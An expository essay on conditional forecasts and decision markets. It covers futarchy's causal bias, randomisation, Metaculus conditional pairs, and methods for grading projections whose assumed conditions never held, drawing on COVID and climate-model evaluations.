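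Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market. Traders bid coin B far above coin A before Bailey revealed the truth about coin B, 24 hours before the close. By the close the prices were correct. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that prices like the early ones would be a bad guide, but blames the order of events, since traders set those prices before the information arrived and the decision came after it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson would run a new market before each time the decision could be made, with "wait" as an extra option.

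Another defender, So8res, argued that Dynomight's reasoning fails for whichever trader pushes a coin into the lead. That trader cannot assume that someone else has found good news about the coin, and should bid only what they believe it is worth. If this is right, the best option may still be chosen, but the prices of options unlikely to be chosen remain unreliable. That is a problem for anyone who wants to know the risk of ignoring a serious danger, because doing nothing may be the option that nobody expects to be chosen.

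The last trader may also profit by lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they have not improved the wind forecast. If the trader falsely says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the trader considers the worse investment, and the trader collects a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

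### Randomising some decisions

If society decided by coin toss whether to mitigate each danger, severe and mild dangers would be equally common among those it left alone, and the observational figure would rise from 19% to 45%. Medical trials assign treatments at random for the same reason. People with high vitamin D levels are about 44% less likely to die in a given year than people with low levels, but they tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces deaths only slightly, if at all.

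Dynomight's version for markets needs only an occasional random choice. The organiser rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision maker decides freely, using the prices as a guide. On 20, the bets stand and a coin toss makes the decision. Traders can win or lose only when the coin decides, so their prices reflect P(X | do(R)). Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts for every option earn strictly more than dishonest ones only if each option has some chance of being chosen, so some randomness is unavoidable.

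Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. In their market, 162 social scientists bet on which of 41 published experiments would give the same result if repeated. The researchers then repeated the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the other 17. They increased the payoffs for experiments that were less likely to be selected, to compensate for the lower odds. The original results replicated for 83% of the top group and 33% of the bottom group. This shows that the procedure is workable, but repeating an experiment that nobody would otherwise have picked costs little and endangers nobody.

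Randomising is harder when more is at stake. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggests making the random choice only 0.1% of the time, but traders then have little reason to research a bet that will almost certainly be refunded. The post proposes offering rewards a thousand times larger and insuring against having to pay them. Some commenters objected that traders would earn more from government bonds. Another pointed out that nobody can randomise the decisions of people who have not agreed to it, such as a company that might sue.

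Hanson would randomly reject about 5% of the changes that a market had approved, which does less harm than randomly adopting bad ones. This should give good estimates of what happens without a change, but estimates of what happens with one could still be biased. Randomising also works only if people stick to the result. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) warns that bias can return if people can manipulate who gets which treatment, or if more of them drop out of one group than another. A government that overruled the random choice whenever a danger looked severe would similarly bring back the lower figure. No responsible government would let a coin decide whether to ignore a possible catastrophe, and Dynomight also hopes that NATO will not choose its no-fly zones at random.

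### Conditioning on the confounding facts

A fact that influences both the response and the outcome is a confounder. If severity is the only one, forecasters can estimate the risk without mitigation for severe and mild dangers separately, then average the two estimates, weighted by how likely each kind of danger is. This gives 45% without anybody forcing inaction. But with ten yes-or-no confounders, there are 1,024 combinations to forecast for each option. People also have to agree on the list of confounders and, in this example, establish afterwards whether the danger was severe.

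Scott Alexander proposed a shortcut in *Mantic Monday* in January 2026. Traders would bet today on what a conditional market's price will be just before the decision, when most confounders are public. In Alexander's example, the Democrats would always produce three percentage points more economic growth than the Republicans, but there is a 25% chance of an oil discovery that would raise growth and help the Republicans win. An ordinary pair of conditional markets would show a Democratic advantage of only 1.4 points. Bets on the prices the day before the election would recover the full three points, because everyone would know about the oil by then. The method fails if voters respond to something that traders do not know.

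Karger and colleagues instead change the question by asking forecasters to assume that the government adopts the policy immediately and everything else stays the same in the short run, so forecasters needn't consider why it did. FutureSearch also asks for effects directly, but tells its AI forecaster to let other people react to the decision. A forecaster therefore has to say what stays fixed as well as which action to imagine. FutureSearch trusts its method only when a specific person has supplied the relevant background and will soon make a decision that is hard to reverse. Those conditions can hold for a grant-maker, but almost none of them hold for a forecast that assumes "the world does nothing about climate change".

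### Which "if" people mean

People who give warnings normally mean the interventional "if", because they want to tell those who can still act what their inaction would cause. Report 9, by Ferguson and colleagues, calculated its no-action scenario this way, keeping the virus the same and removing the response. Forecasters in March 2020 could reasonably have given a lower figure if they had instead estimated deaths given the observation that neither the government nor the public reacted, because a country would probably carry on as normal only if the virus had turned out to be mild.

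A forecasting question normally measures the observational "if", whatever its author intended. Platforms score the forecast only if the condition occurs, so forecasters do best by imagining how it would come about. This scoring gives them no such reason to answer the interventional question. No single real-world outcome can settle that question, but researchers can score answers to it in simulated worlds.

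The observational figure is also the right one for someone who cannot influence the response. Suppose a council sees a confidential survey and then decides against flood defences. A resident who learns of this and is considering whether to move should treat the decision as evidence about the flood risk. The council should not be reassured by the same figure while it is still deciding. In the example of severe and mild dangers, people who agree about everything may give a warning of 45% and a forecast of 19%.

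## Conditional questions on forecasting platforms

The forecasting platform Metaculus collects probabilities from its users and publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On prediction markets such as Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi, the price of a bet serves as the probability. Either kind of platform can host questions about what will happen if a government or company responds to a danger. But if the response never comes, Metaculus does not score the forecasts and a market returns the traders' money, so forecasters have little reason to study responses they think unlikely.

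### How Metaculus pairs a condition with an outcome

Metaculus (2023) introduced "conditional pairs" in February 2023. To create one, a user chooses two yes-or-no questions already on the site. The parent question sets the condition, and the child question is about the outcome. Forecasters then enter two probabilities for the child question, one assuming the condition occurs (the "if yes" branch) and one assuming it doesn't (the "if no" branch).

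In the launch example, the parent question was whether the search engine Bing would have more than 5% of the market in March 2024. The child question was whether the value of Alphabet, which owns Google, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave the fall a probability of 56% if Bing exceeded 5% and 44% if it did not. If Bing fell short, Metaculus would annul the "if yes" branch, cancelling it without a score. The "if no" branch would stay open until the answer about Alphabet was known, and Metaculus would then score the 44% like any other forecast.

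Metaculus distinguishes an annulled question from an "ambiguous" one, where nobody can establish what happened. For example, a question might ask whether a town will flood if it builds no defences. Metaculus annuls the question if the town builds them, and calls it ambiguous if the town builds none but reports conflict over whether it flooded. Until April 2023 the site used "ambiguous" for both.

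A person's forecasts for when the condition holds and when it doesn't, each weighted by the probability of that case, add up to an unconditional forecast, but this sum may not match the person's direct answer. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes an expert who puts an event at about 10%, then thinks through a related condition and gives answers that imply 13%. The post treats such a mismatch as a sign that the condition made the expert think harder.

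In May 2023 Metaculus extended conditional pairs to outcomes that are numbers or dates, so forecasters could estimate when something would happen if the condition was met and if it was not. The condition must still be a yes-or-no question, so a condition about how much governments spend on flood defences needs a threshold, such as more than $10 billion.

To promote the feature, Metaculus ran a tournament from October 2023 to December 2024 (*Conditional Cup*, 2023). It planned about 60 conditional questions, one a week.

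### Refunded bets and joint outcomes

A conditional bet that is refunded if its condition fails works like a share with three possible payoffs (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012, *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*). If the market probability of the outcome, given the condition, is 60%, a share costs 60 cents. It pays $1 if the condition and the outcome both occur, nothing if only the condition occurs, and 60 cents if the condition fails.

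The alternative is to let people bet on each combination of condition and outcome, without refunds. Suppose shares that pay $1 trade at these prices:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1 cent | 9 cents | 10 cents |
| No treaty | 27 cents | 63 cents | 90 cents |

Dividing the price of the joint outcome by the price of the condition gives the conditional probability:

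P(catastrophe | treaty) = P(catastrophe and treaty) / P(treaty) = 1/10 = 10%

Without a treaty, the figure is 27/90, or 30%. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives a reason for dividing this way. Suppose a forecaster faces 100 similar situations and correctly expects a treaty in 20 and a treaty followed by catastrophe in five. Only a forecast of 5/20, or 25%, will match how often catastrophe occurs in the 20 with a treaty, and the other 80 don't affect whether that forecast was right.

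The two designs can produce the same bet. Sun and colleagues show that a refundable share bought for 60 cents is equivalent to one share that pays $1 if the condition and outcome both occur, plus another that pays 60 cents if the condition does not occur. If the condition has a 10% chance of occurring, these two shares would cost 6 cents and 54 cents.

Markets with refundable shares and joint-outcome markets differ in what traders can do with their profits. Bailey (2025), in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, imagines a trader who buys 100 refundable shares at 50 cents and sells them at 75 cents, making €25. If the condition then fails, the market has to undo both trades and take back the €25, so it cannot let the trader withdraw the money before the condition is settled. In a joint-outcome market, the same trades leave the trader with shares that pay €25 if the condition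 occurs and nothing otherwise, and the trader can sell these at once. They are worth about €2.50 if the condition has a 10% chance, or about 50 cents if it has a 2% chance.

Joint-outcome markets are less reliable for unlikely conditions, because the conditional forecast comes from dividing one small price by another. If a contract on a treaty costs 2 cents and prices move in whole cents, a joint price of 1 cent implies a 50% risk and a joint price of 2 cents implies certainty. The number of combinations also doubles with every yes-or-no question added, so 20 questions produce more than a million. Sun and colleagues wrote that existing systems could handle no more than about 20 related questions, and they developed a method that saves work by recording only direct dependencies between questions.

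### Why forecasters neglect unlikely conditions

If a treaty has a 2% chance of happening, a forecast in the "if treaty" branch is scored only about one time in fifty. Suppose a forecaster would say 50% without any research, and a week's work would show that the right figure is 10%. Under the Brier score (squared error), the research improves the expected score by 0.40², or 0.16, if the treaty happens. Weighted by the 2% chance of a treaty, the improvement is only 0.0032. The forecaster could gain as much by correcting an error of less than six percentage points in the "if no treaty" branch.

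A conditional forecast is scored only if the condition occurs, so forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe about that case, provided that their forecast does not influence whether the condition occurs. The danger is that they will enter a careless number and nobody will notice.

Comparing the careless conditional forecast with an unconditional one will not reveal the mistake either. If a treaty has a 2% chance and the risk without it is 30%, changing the risk with the treaty from 50% to 10% moves the unconditional forecast only from 30.4% to 29.6%. For the same reason, people who look for the most informative questions may pass over unlikely responses. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* ranks conditions by how much a forecaster would learn about the outcome from finding out whether the condition is met. By that measure, a treaty that cuts the risk from 30%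 to 10% is about fourteen times as informative if it has a 50% chance as if it has a 2% chance. But a government considering a treaty needs to know what it would achieve, even if other people think it is unlikely.

The chance of being scored can also shrink while a question is open. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked whether leading AI companies would commit to constraining their systems' capabilities before 2026. Forecasters put the chance at 10% in June 2025, but Metaculus showed 0.5% in November. An "if yes" forecast updated in November therefore had about a 1 in 200 chance of being scored.

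Another pair of conditional questions on Metaculus asks whether humans will be extinct by 2100, depending on whether OpenAI solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, before the end of June 2027. The parent question, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023), had a probability of 1% in September 2025. The "if yes" branch would therefore have about a 1% chance of being scored. Even then, a forecaster who gave a low risk of extinction would have to wait until 2100 for credit, and one who correctly gave a high risk would get none because humans would be extinct.

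Metaculus' *If there's a fatality from an offensive nuclear detonation by 2024* (2021) asked whether forecasters would have seen the detonation coming. Eighty-seven people answered, and their combined forecast was 50%. No detonation happened, so Metaculus annulled the question on 1 January 2024 and the forecast was never scored.

A market that guides a decision can give every action some chance of being chosen, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) requires, but a platform that asks about a treaty cannot control whether governments sign it. The platform could multiply the score by fifty for a forecast whose condition had a 2% chance of being met, but a forecaster's whole record might then depend on one lucky guess.

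### The cost of waiting for a refund

A refund protects traders from losing money when a condition fails, but it does not pay them for waiting. Suppose a trader spends $100 on an outcome that costs 50 cents a share and thinks its true probability is 75%. The expected profit is $50 if the condition occurs, but if the condition has only a 2% chance of occurring, the overall expected profit is $1. If the money is tied up for four years and could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, the trader gives up about $17 to make the bet.

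A condition with a distant deadline can tie up money for longer than people expect. If the condition is "a treaty before 2040", a treaty signed in 2028 settles it immediately, but without a treaty it stays open until 2040. People who bet on the "no treaty" branch have to wait until then, even if they were sure all along that governments would not sign.

Sun and colleagues point out that simple markets can hold more of a trader's money than is at risk. Suppose a trader buys a refundable share at 60 cents under each of five possible government responses, at most one of which can happen. The shares cost $3 in total, but at least four of the bets will be refunded, so the trader can lose no more than 60 cents. They developed a method that calculates the least a trader could be left with and frees that amount for other bets.

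### Questions about catastrophe and AI policy

These five pairs from Metaculus had conditions with deadlines before 2026 or, in the case of TikTok, a condition that has occurred.

| Condition | Outcome | Forecasters | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026 | Date of artificial general intelligence | 15 | 16 May 2030 (annulled) | 15 April 2028 |
| US restricts compute before 2026 | Date AIs are capable of developing AI software | 12 | 13 July 2028 (annulled) | 10 April 2027 |
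| LLM passes ARA before 2025 | LLM training paused for dangerous capability | 28 | 3% (annulled) | 1% (resolved no) |
| Armed conflict between China and Taiwan by 2024 | Fatality due to nuclear detonation by 2025 | 25 | 2% (annulled) | 1% (resolved no) |
| US TikTok ban or forced sale | US–China AI treaty | 11 | 1% (resolved no) | 5% (annulled) |

Two of the conditions are responses to the risks of AI. Forecasters on Metaculus expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, to arrive about two years later if three companies committed to restraint. They expected AI that can develop AI software to arrive about 15 months later if the United States restricted the computing power used to build AI. For the reasons given in the previous section, neither gap necessarily measures what the response would achieve. Both pairs of questions are also about when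 AI will reach a certain ability, and a forecaster could expect a two-year delay but think it would make no difference to the risk of catastrophe.

In the pair of questions about a large language model (LLM), the response is the outcome being forecast, which reverses the usual order. The 28 forecasters on Metaculus thought a pause in training only slightly more likely if a model passed a test of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. An expected-response baseline requires an estimate like this, but Metaculus never scored the 3% forecast because no model passed in time.

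The Metaculus pair on Taiwan is about a catastrophe, but its condition is a war rather than a preventive measure. Another Metaculus pair has a ban on TikTok as its condition, which is a government policy but not a response to the danger of AI. It is the only one of the five pairs whose "if yes" branch was not annulled.

Conditional questions about catastrophe are often conditional on the danger itself and do not specify a response to it. In June 2026, 468 forecasters on Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* gave a 25% probability that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to a failure of AI. In September 2025, 309 forecasters on another question in the series gave a 30% probability that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of humanity. A government cannot learn from these forecasts how much a law or treaty would reduce the risk.

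Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* comes closer. Its traders bet on whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, under eight conditions taken from a research study. In May 2026, the probability given an AI catastrophe before 2050 was 66% if the response was insufficient and 4% if it was not. The probability was 45% if someone had shut down an AI system for seeking power and 13% if nobody had. Someone who read those last two figures as the effects of a shutdown policy would conclude that shutting down dangerous AI endangers humanity. Only two people had traded in the market, so the figures may reflect little more than their opinions.

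The Metaculus pairs drew more forecasters, between 11 and 28, but two or three people could still move the median. Ordinary questions about similar responses attract more people. A question on whether the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 had 144 forecasters, and Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had 820 in July 2026. The Ragnarök questions show that conditional wording does not always keep people away, but they ask for one number instead of two, and one has been open since 2019.

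### Vague conditions and deadlines in the wrong order

Short titles can make a condition sound stronger than it is. "3 AI labs constrain capabilities" would count as met if the companies issued a joint statement committing to do so, even if they then ignored it. "OpenAI solves alignment" would count as met if OpenAI announced that it had, even if the solution did not work.

Words such as "insufficient" cause a worse problem. In August 2025, 34 forecasters on Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave a 78% probability that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. Unless the question's rules define a sufficient response in advance, people will judge the response by what happened afterwards. On Manifold, this could make the gap between 66% and 4% almost meaningless, because everyone would call the response insufficient if AI nearly wiped out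 humanity.

People could also disagree about what counts as "strong regulation". One person might count a law requiring companies to report accidents, while another might count only a law that lets officials stop a model's release. Even a definition may not prevent arguments. *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket question on whether the United States would invade Venezuela, with an invasion defined as an offensive intended to establish control over territory. American forces bombed the country and captured its president in January 2026, but the question still resolved as no. A conditional question can lead to this kind of dispute over both its condition and its outcome.

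In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Abaluck (2026) proposes that regulators use conditional forecasts to decide when to step in, and lists what each forecast must specify. In the worked example, the condition is that OpenAI makes a model called GPT-7 generally available to software developers before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The outcome is a biological incident anywhere in the world that kills at least a million people by June 2029. Access to GPT-7 must have contributed substantially to the incident.

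This condition is much better than "if AI is poorly regulated" because it specifies the actor and the missing response. But Abaluck gives the safeguards only as examples: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, checking the identity of customers who ask high-risk questions, and restricting access by tier. If OpenAI adopted two of the three, forecasters would have to guess whether the condition held.

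Abaluck's requirement that GPT-7 contributed to the deaths also ensures that the outcome comes after the condition. Metaculus pairs can lack this protection because they reuse existing questions and their deadlines. In the Taiwan pair, a nuclear detonation a few months before the fighting began could have counted as an outcome "if yes". Another launch example asks whether the United States will restrict computing power before 2050 if machines match human intelligence by 2040. If Congress imposed restrictions in 2030 and machines reached parity in 2038, the "if yes" question would resolve yes, although parity had not prompted the restrictions. Question writers could avoid this by writing a child question that counts only events after the condition occurs.

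### Which platforms still offer conditional questions

Metaculus still explained conditional pairs in its help pages in October 2025, and it annulled branches of the pairs on AI restraint and computing power after their conditions failed at the end of that year. But the site seems to be focusing on other work. Metaculus' *News* for February to October 2025 lists no announcements about conditional pairs and no second Conditional Cup. It does list question links, an experimental feature introduced in August 2025 that lets users mark one question as relevant to another.

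In February 2026 the site offered $5,000 in prizes for these links. Each participant's links guide an AI forecaster, which competes against another that uses no links (Hickman, 2026, *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool*). The contest scores the AI forecasters on ordinary questions, so it avoids annulling half of each forecast. But it gives participants no direct reward for working out what would happen under a response that nobody expects.

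The play-money platform Manifold still had its market on human near-extinction open in May 2026. The large real-money platforms have far more traders, but *Mantic Monday* reported in January 2026 that sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. It suggested that these platforms lacked the questions that important disagreements depend on, partly because some of those questions are conditional.

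Kalshi lets people bet on a response to AI risk. In June 2026, the price of its contract, shown on the trading site Solflare under the title *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, implied a 13% chance that xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI would pause some research or training before 2027. That is an estimate of P(R), the probability of the response. Estimating P(X | R) from prices would also require a contract that pays only if a company pauses and a catastrophe still follows.

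## Judging a forecast whose condition never came true

When a forecast's condition is not met, a platform such as Metaculus annuls the question, and nobody learns whether the forecast was any good. A no-action baseline has much the same problem once somebody acts. The CDC's Ebola projection was about 29 times the reported count, but nobody can rerun the epidemic without intervention to see how much of that gap came from the response and how much from the model's error.

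Researchers can estimate the two contributions when similar events happen in many places, or when a well-tested theory links the condition to the outcome. They have neither similar events nor a well-tested theory for a sudden catastrophe that can happen only once.

### Separating model error from changed conditions

*Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) attributes the gap between a projection and what happened to two sources. Scenario deviation is the difference between the conditions the projection assumed and those that occurred. Model miscalibration is the error the projection would have had even if its assumed conditions had occurred.

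Let a stand for the assumed conditions and r for the real ones. Write m(a) for the model's projection, y(a) for what would really have happened under the assumed conditions, and y(r) for what did happen. Then:

m(a) − y(r) = [m(a) − y(a)] + [y(a) − y(r)]

The left side is the observable gap. The first bracket is model miscalibration, and the second is the effect of scenario deviation. The equation always holds because y(a) cancels out, but it is difficult to apply because nobody observes y(a).

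Suppose a model projects how many people in a state will need hospital treatment during an epidemic if vaccination reaches 30%, and how many if it reaches 50%. Vaccination actually reaches 40%, and 35,000 people go to hospital. Suppose we also somehow know what would have happened at 30% and 50%.

| | 30% assumed | 50% assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Projected patients | 50,000 | 35,000 |
| Patients if the assumption had held | 45,000 | 25,000 |
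| Actual patients, at 40% | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Model miscalibration | +5,000 | +10,000 |
| Effect of scenario deviation | +10,000 | −10,000 |
| Visible gap | +15,000 | 0 |

The 50% projection matches the record exactly, but only because two errors of 10,000 cancel. The model overestimated the number of patients at that level of vaccination, and the state vaccinated fewer people than the scenario assumed. Howerton and Lessler therefore define a "total error" that adds the absolute values of the two errors. This total is 15,000 for the 30% projection and 20,000 for the 50% projection.

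The hidden error could also mislead a health official. According to the model, raising vaccination from 30% to 50% keeps 15,000 people out of hospital, when the real figure is 20,000.

Rerunning the model with the actual 40% vaccination rate and comparing the result with the record tests the model only at that rate. Two models that both gave 35,000 patients at 40% could give 60,000 and 200,000 with no vaccination, and no one could tell from the record which to believe. The problem is worst for no-action baselines, since they often assume conditions far from any that occur.

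### Three ways to estimate the model's error

The simplest method is to grade only the scenarios that turned out close to reality, which requires deciding how close is close enough. A loose rule mixes scenario deviation with model error, and a strict one may leave nothing to grade. In the example, both scenarios are ten points from the actual 40%. Grading both would give an error of 15,000 for one projection and zero for the other, although the model's own errors were 5,000 and 10,000. Howerton and Lessler recommend this method only when the alternatives are impossible.

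If the model made projections for many states, researchers can instead rerun it for each state with the vaccination level that occurred there, and look for a pattern in the errors. Suppose the reruns are 6,250 patients too high in states that reached 35%, 7,500 too high at 40% and 8,750 too high at 45%. A straight line through those points gives errors of 5,000 at 30% and 10,000 at 50%, which are the correct figures. The modellers must rerun their models without using anything they have learned since, although they have an incentive to improve their grades.

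The remaining method uses the records of other states, rather than the model, to estimate what would have happened. If similar states had 40,000 patients at 35% and 30,000 at 45%, a straight line through those points gives 45,000 at 30% and 25,000 at 50%. Subtracting these from the projections again gives errors of 5,000 and 10,000. But researchers have to allow for confounders, since states may vaccinate more people when their outbreaks are worse.

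Howerton and Lessler tried all three methods on simulated epidemics, where they could calculate the right answers. They created 50 locations where the disease spread at different rates and vaccination reached between 30% and 50%. They then used imperfect models to project the size of each epidemic at exactly 30% and 50% vaccination.

Grading the closest scenario gave biased results for both levels of vaccination. The researchers tested the other two methods on 20 combinations of model and scenario. They counted a method as successful when a statistical test found no significant difference between the spread of errors it recovered across locations and the true spread, which is a fairly lenient standard. Fitting the errors from reruns succeeded in 14 combinations, and estimating the missing outcomes in 10.

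Howerton and Lessler nevertheless prefer to estimate the missing outcomes in most cases, because there are well-established methods for it. In their simulation, that approach depended on each location's true rate of spread, which nobody would know exactly in practice. It also overestimated the size of epidemics at 30% vaccination where the disease spread fastest. A simple statistical curve can miss herd immunity, which slows an outbreak as fewer people remain to infect, whereas epidemic models allow for it. Where possible, Howerton and Lessler would use both methods and compare the results.

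The test was also easy in other ways. The models had almost the right structure, the data were perfect, and the assumed levels of 30% and 50% were at the edges of the range that occurred. Someone grading a projection that assumed no vaccination would have to extend the pattern far beyond the data.

### What makes a scenario testable

A scenario's design largely determines whether anyone can grade it later. People must be able to measure the condition afterwards, preferably on a continuous scale, and its value must differ between places so that evaluators have a pattern to fit. If the scenario combines two conditions, such as vaccination and mask-wearing, evaluators need enough data to estimate their joint effect.

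Every projection also contains assumptions that stay the same in all its scenarios, such as how well the vaccine works. If the vaccine turns out weaker than assumed, evaluators could call this either a failed condition, which would not count against the model, or a mistake in the model. Howerton and Lessler recommend writing the evaluation plan when designing the scenarios, so that nobody can pick the more flattering answer later. Such a plan for Y2K would have required forecasters to say in advance whether patches from foreign software companies counted as preparation by Italy and Russia.

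Even a carefully specified scenario may remain untestable if the catastrophe would affect the whole world at once, because there is no other world with a different response to compare. Researchers can still test parts of the forecast that vary from place to place, such as how quickly a disease spreads under different restrictions. Probabilities are harder to test. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of catastrophe and the condition holds, the catastrophe will either happen or not, and that single outcome can't establish whether 60% was right. Howerton and Lessler tested single-number projections and left probabilities for later work.

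### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Researchers have graded conditional projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub using only the scenarios that were close to what happened. The Hub, formed in December 2020, gave teams of modellers the same scenarios. Each round normally had four, which combined two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less contagious variant. Between four and nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for three months to a year ahead, and the Hub combined their results. It produced nearly 1.8 million projections for the country and its states.

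In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first compared the scenarios with events. For 14 of the 19 factors they could check, the real value fell between the high and low assumptions, in most cases for at least half of the projection period. But they lacked the data to check assumptions about social distancing and similar measures, so even in this large exercise they could not establish how closely that part of the assumed response had matched the real one.

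The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks (median 16) before a variant that their designers had not anticipated became dominant. This happened in seven of the 14 published rounds, and the Hub withheld another round because Omicron arrived before its release. An average of five weeks passed between finalizing the scenarios and publishing the results.

To grade the models, the researchers discarded the weeks after an unexpected variant had taken over. For each remaining week they kept the scenario closest to reality, or two if they could not choose between them. This left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week. Even for this selection, the Hub's 95% ranges contained the actual figure only about 79% of the time. The typical individual team's ranges did so only about 40% of the time, so combining the teams helped a great deal.

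The combined projections also had errors 39% to 58% lower than those of a simple rule that cases, admissions and deaths would stay at their current levels. They did less well than a separate project's forecasts, which were made only four weeks ahead and usually with more recent data. They were weakest at predicting increases, correctly identifying only 24% of the periods when numbers were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning.

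If failed conditions were the main source of error, the scenarios closest to reality should have scored best. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons, or 57%. In the rest, the Hub scored better with scenarios further from reality, or with the weeks after an unexpected variant included. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues took this as a sign that the projections had sometimes been accurate because errors cancelled, as in the example with two errors of 10,000. The score usually stayed the same or improved when the weeks after a new variant took over were removed, but this was partly because those weeks were further ahead and harder to predict anyway.

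A projection can fail even when its scenario is right about everything it specifies, because the outcome may also depend on conditions left out of the scenario, such as how people respond. The Hub's scenarios for mid-2021 correctly bracketed how contagious Delta was, but the projections badly missed the size and timing of the wave. The researchers suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than expected, that Delta differed from earlier variants in ways besides contagiousness, and that people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer. When Omicron arrived, early data from South Africa helped the scenario designers, people's behaviour stayed fairly stable, and the projections were accurate over three months.

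A warning can be useful even if it scores poorly. The Delta projections, for example, alerted officials to a likely resurgence. The models may also have compared policies well despite errors in their totals, but Howerton, Contamin and colleagues did not test that.

### Old climate models and actual emissions

Climate scientists can express most of the conditions behind a warming projection as one number, called forcing. This is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre. A projection can be wrong because the assumed forcing was wrong or because the model's physics was wrong. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 for both kinds of error.

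They first compared projected and actual warming over time. Then they compared how much warming each model produced per unit of forcing with the corresponding figure for the real world. To put the result in degrees, they multiplied it by 3.7, the forcing in watts per square metre from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 watts per square metre of extra forcing, but the actual forcing was only 0.8 and the world warmed by 0.4°C. The projection was 50% too high. But the ratio of warming to forcing was the same in both cases, equivalent to 1.85°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the whole error came from the assumed forcing.

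Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with actual warming over time. Of the other seven, four were too warm and three too cool. After allowing for the difference in forcing, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

The best-known case is the projection by the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues that featured in testimony to Congress in 1988. The scenario they considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, which critics have cited against climate models. Part of the error arose because forcing in the scenario rose 27% faster than actual forcing, mainly because Hansen's team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. After correcting for this (1.54 / 1.27), the model still produced about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing. Hausfather and colleagues count the model as consistent with observations because that difference is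 within the measurement uncertainty.

The same correction showed that some models had been right by luck. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection came very close to the actual warming. But its model was too sensitive, because it assumed that the atmosphere responds to extra heating at once and ignored the heat that the oceans absorb. Its forcing was also too low, because it left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. The table gives skill scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no warming.

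| Projection | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, most plausible emissions | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, drastic emission cuts | 0.66 | 0.28 |

The average score across all the models was 0.69 by either measure, because the correction raised some scores and lowered others. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, says J. S. Sawyer's 1972 projection was the most accurate early one for both temperature and forcing, but calls its accuracy "somewhat fortuitous".

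The method fails for Hansen's scenario with drastic cuts. That scenario came from the same model as the other two, so its physics was no worse, but its forcing hardly changed after 2000, whereas real forcing kept rising. Because temperatures take time to catch up with past heating, dividing the change in temperature by the change in forcing no longer gives a fair comparison. We therefore cannot use the method to check whether the model was right about a world that made drastic cuts, which is what a government considering them would most like to know.

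This study of climate change shows that researchers can sometimes test a conditional warning with only one planet to observe. The test was possible because the damage builds up gradually, instruments record it every year, and the ratio between cause and effect is, for physical reasons, roughly constant. A forecaster of a sudden catastrophe has no such series of small changes to check.

### Replaying a simulated world

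Researchers can replay history in a simulation. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, used this approach in a programme called FOCUS. The programme aimed to improve analysts' answers to questions such as how events would have changed if a leader had acted differently on a certain date. No one can check those answers in the real world, so hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations instead.

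*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a similar test for AI forecasters, built from Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, such as how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240. The computer then continues the game, and the researchers score the forecasts.

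For a conditional question, the researchers copy the saved game at turn 60, change one thing to make the condition true, and let the copy run. They can then score a forecast of the interventional probability, P(X | do(R)), against the actual result in that copy.

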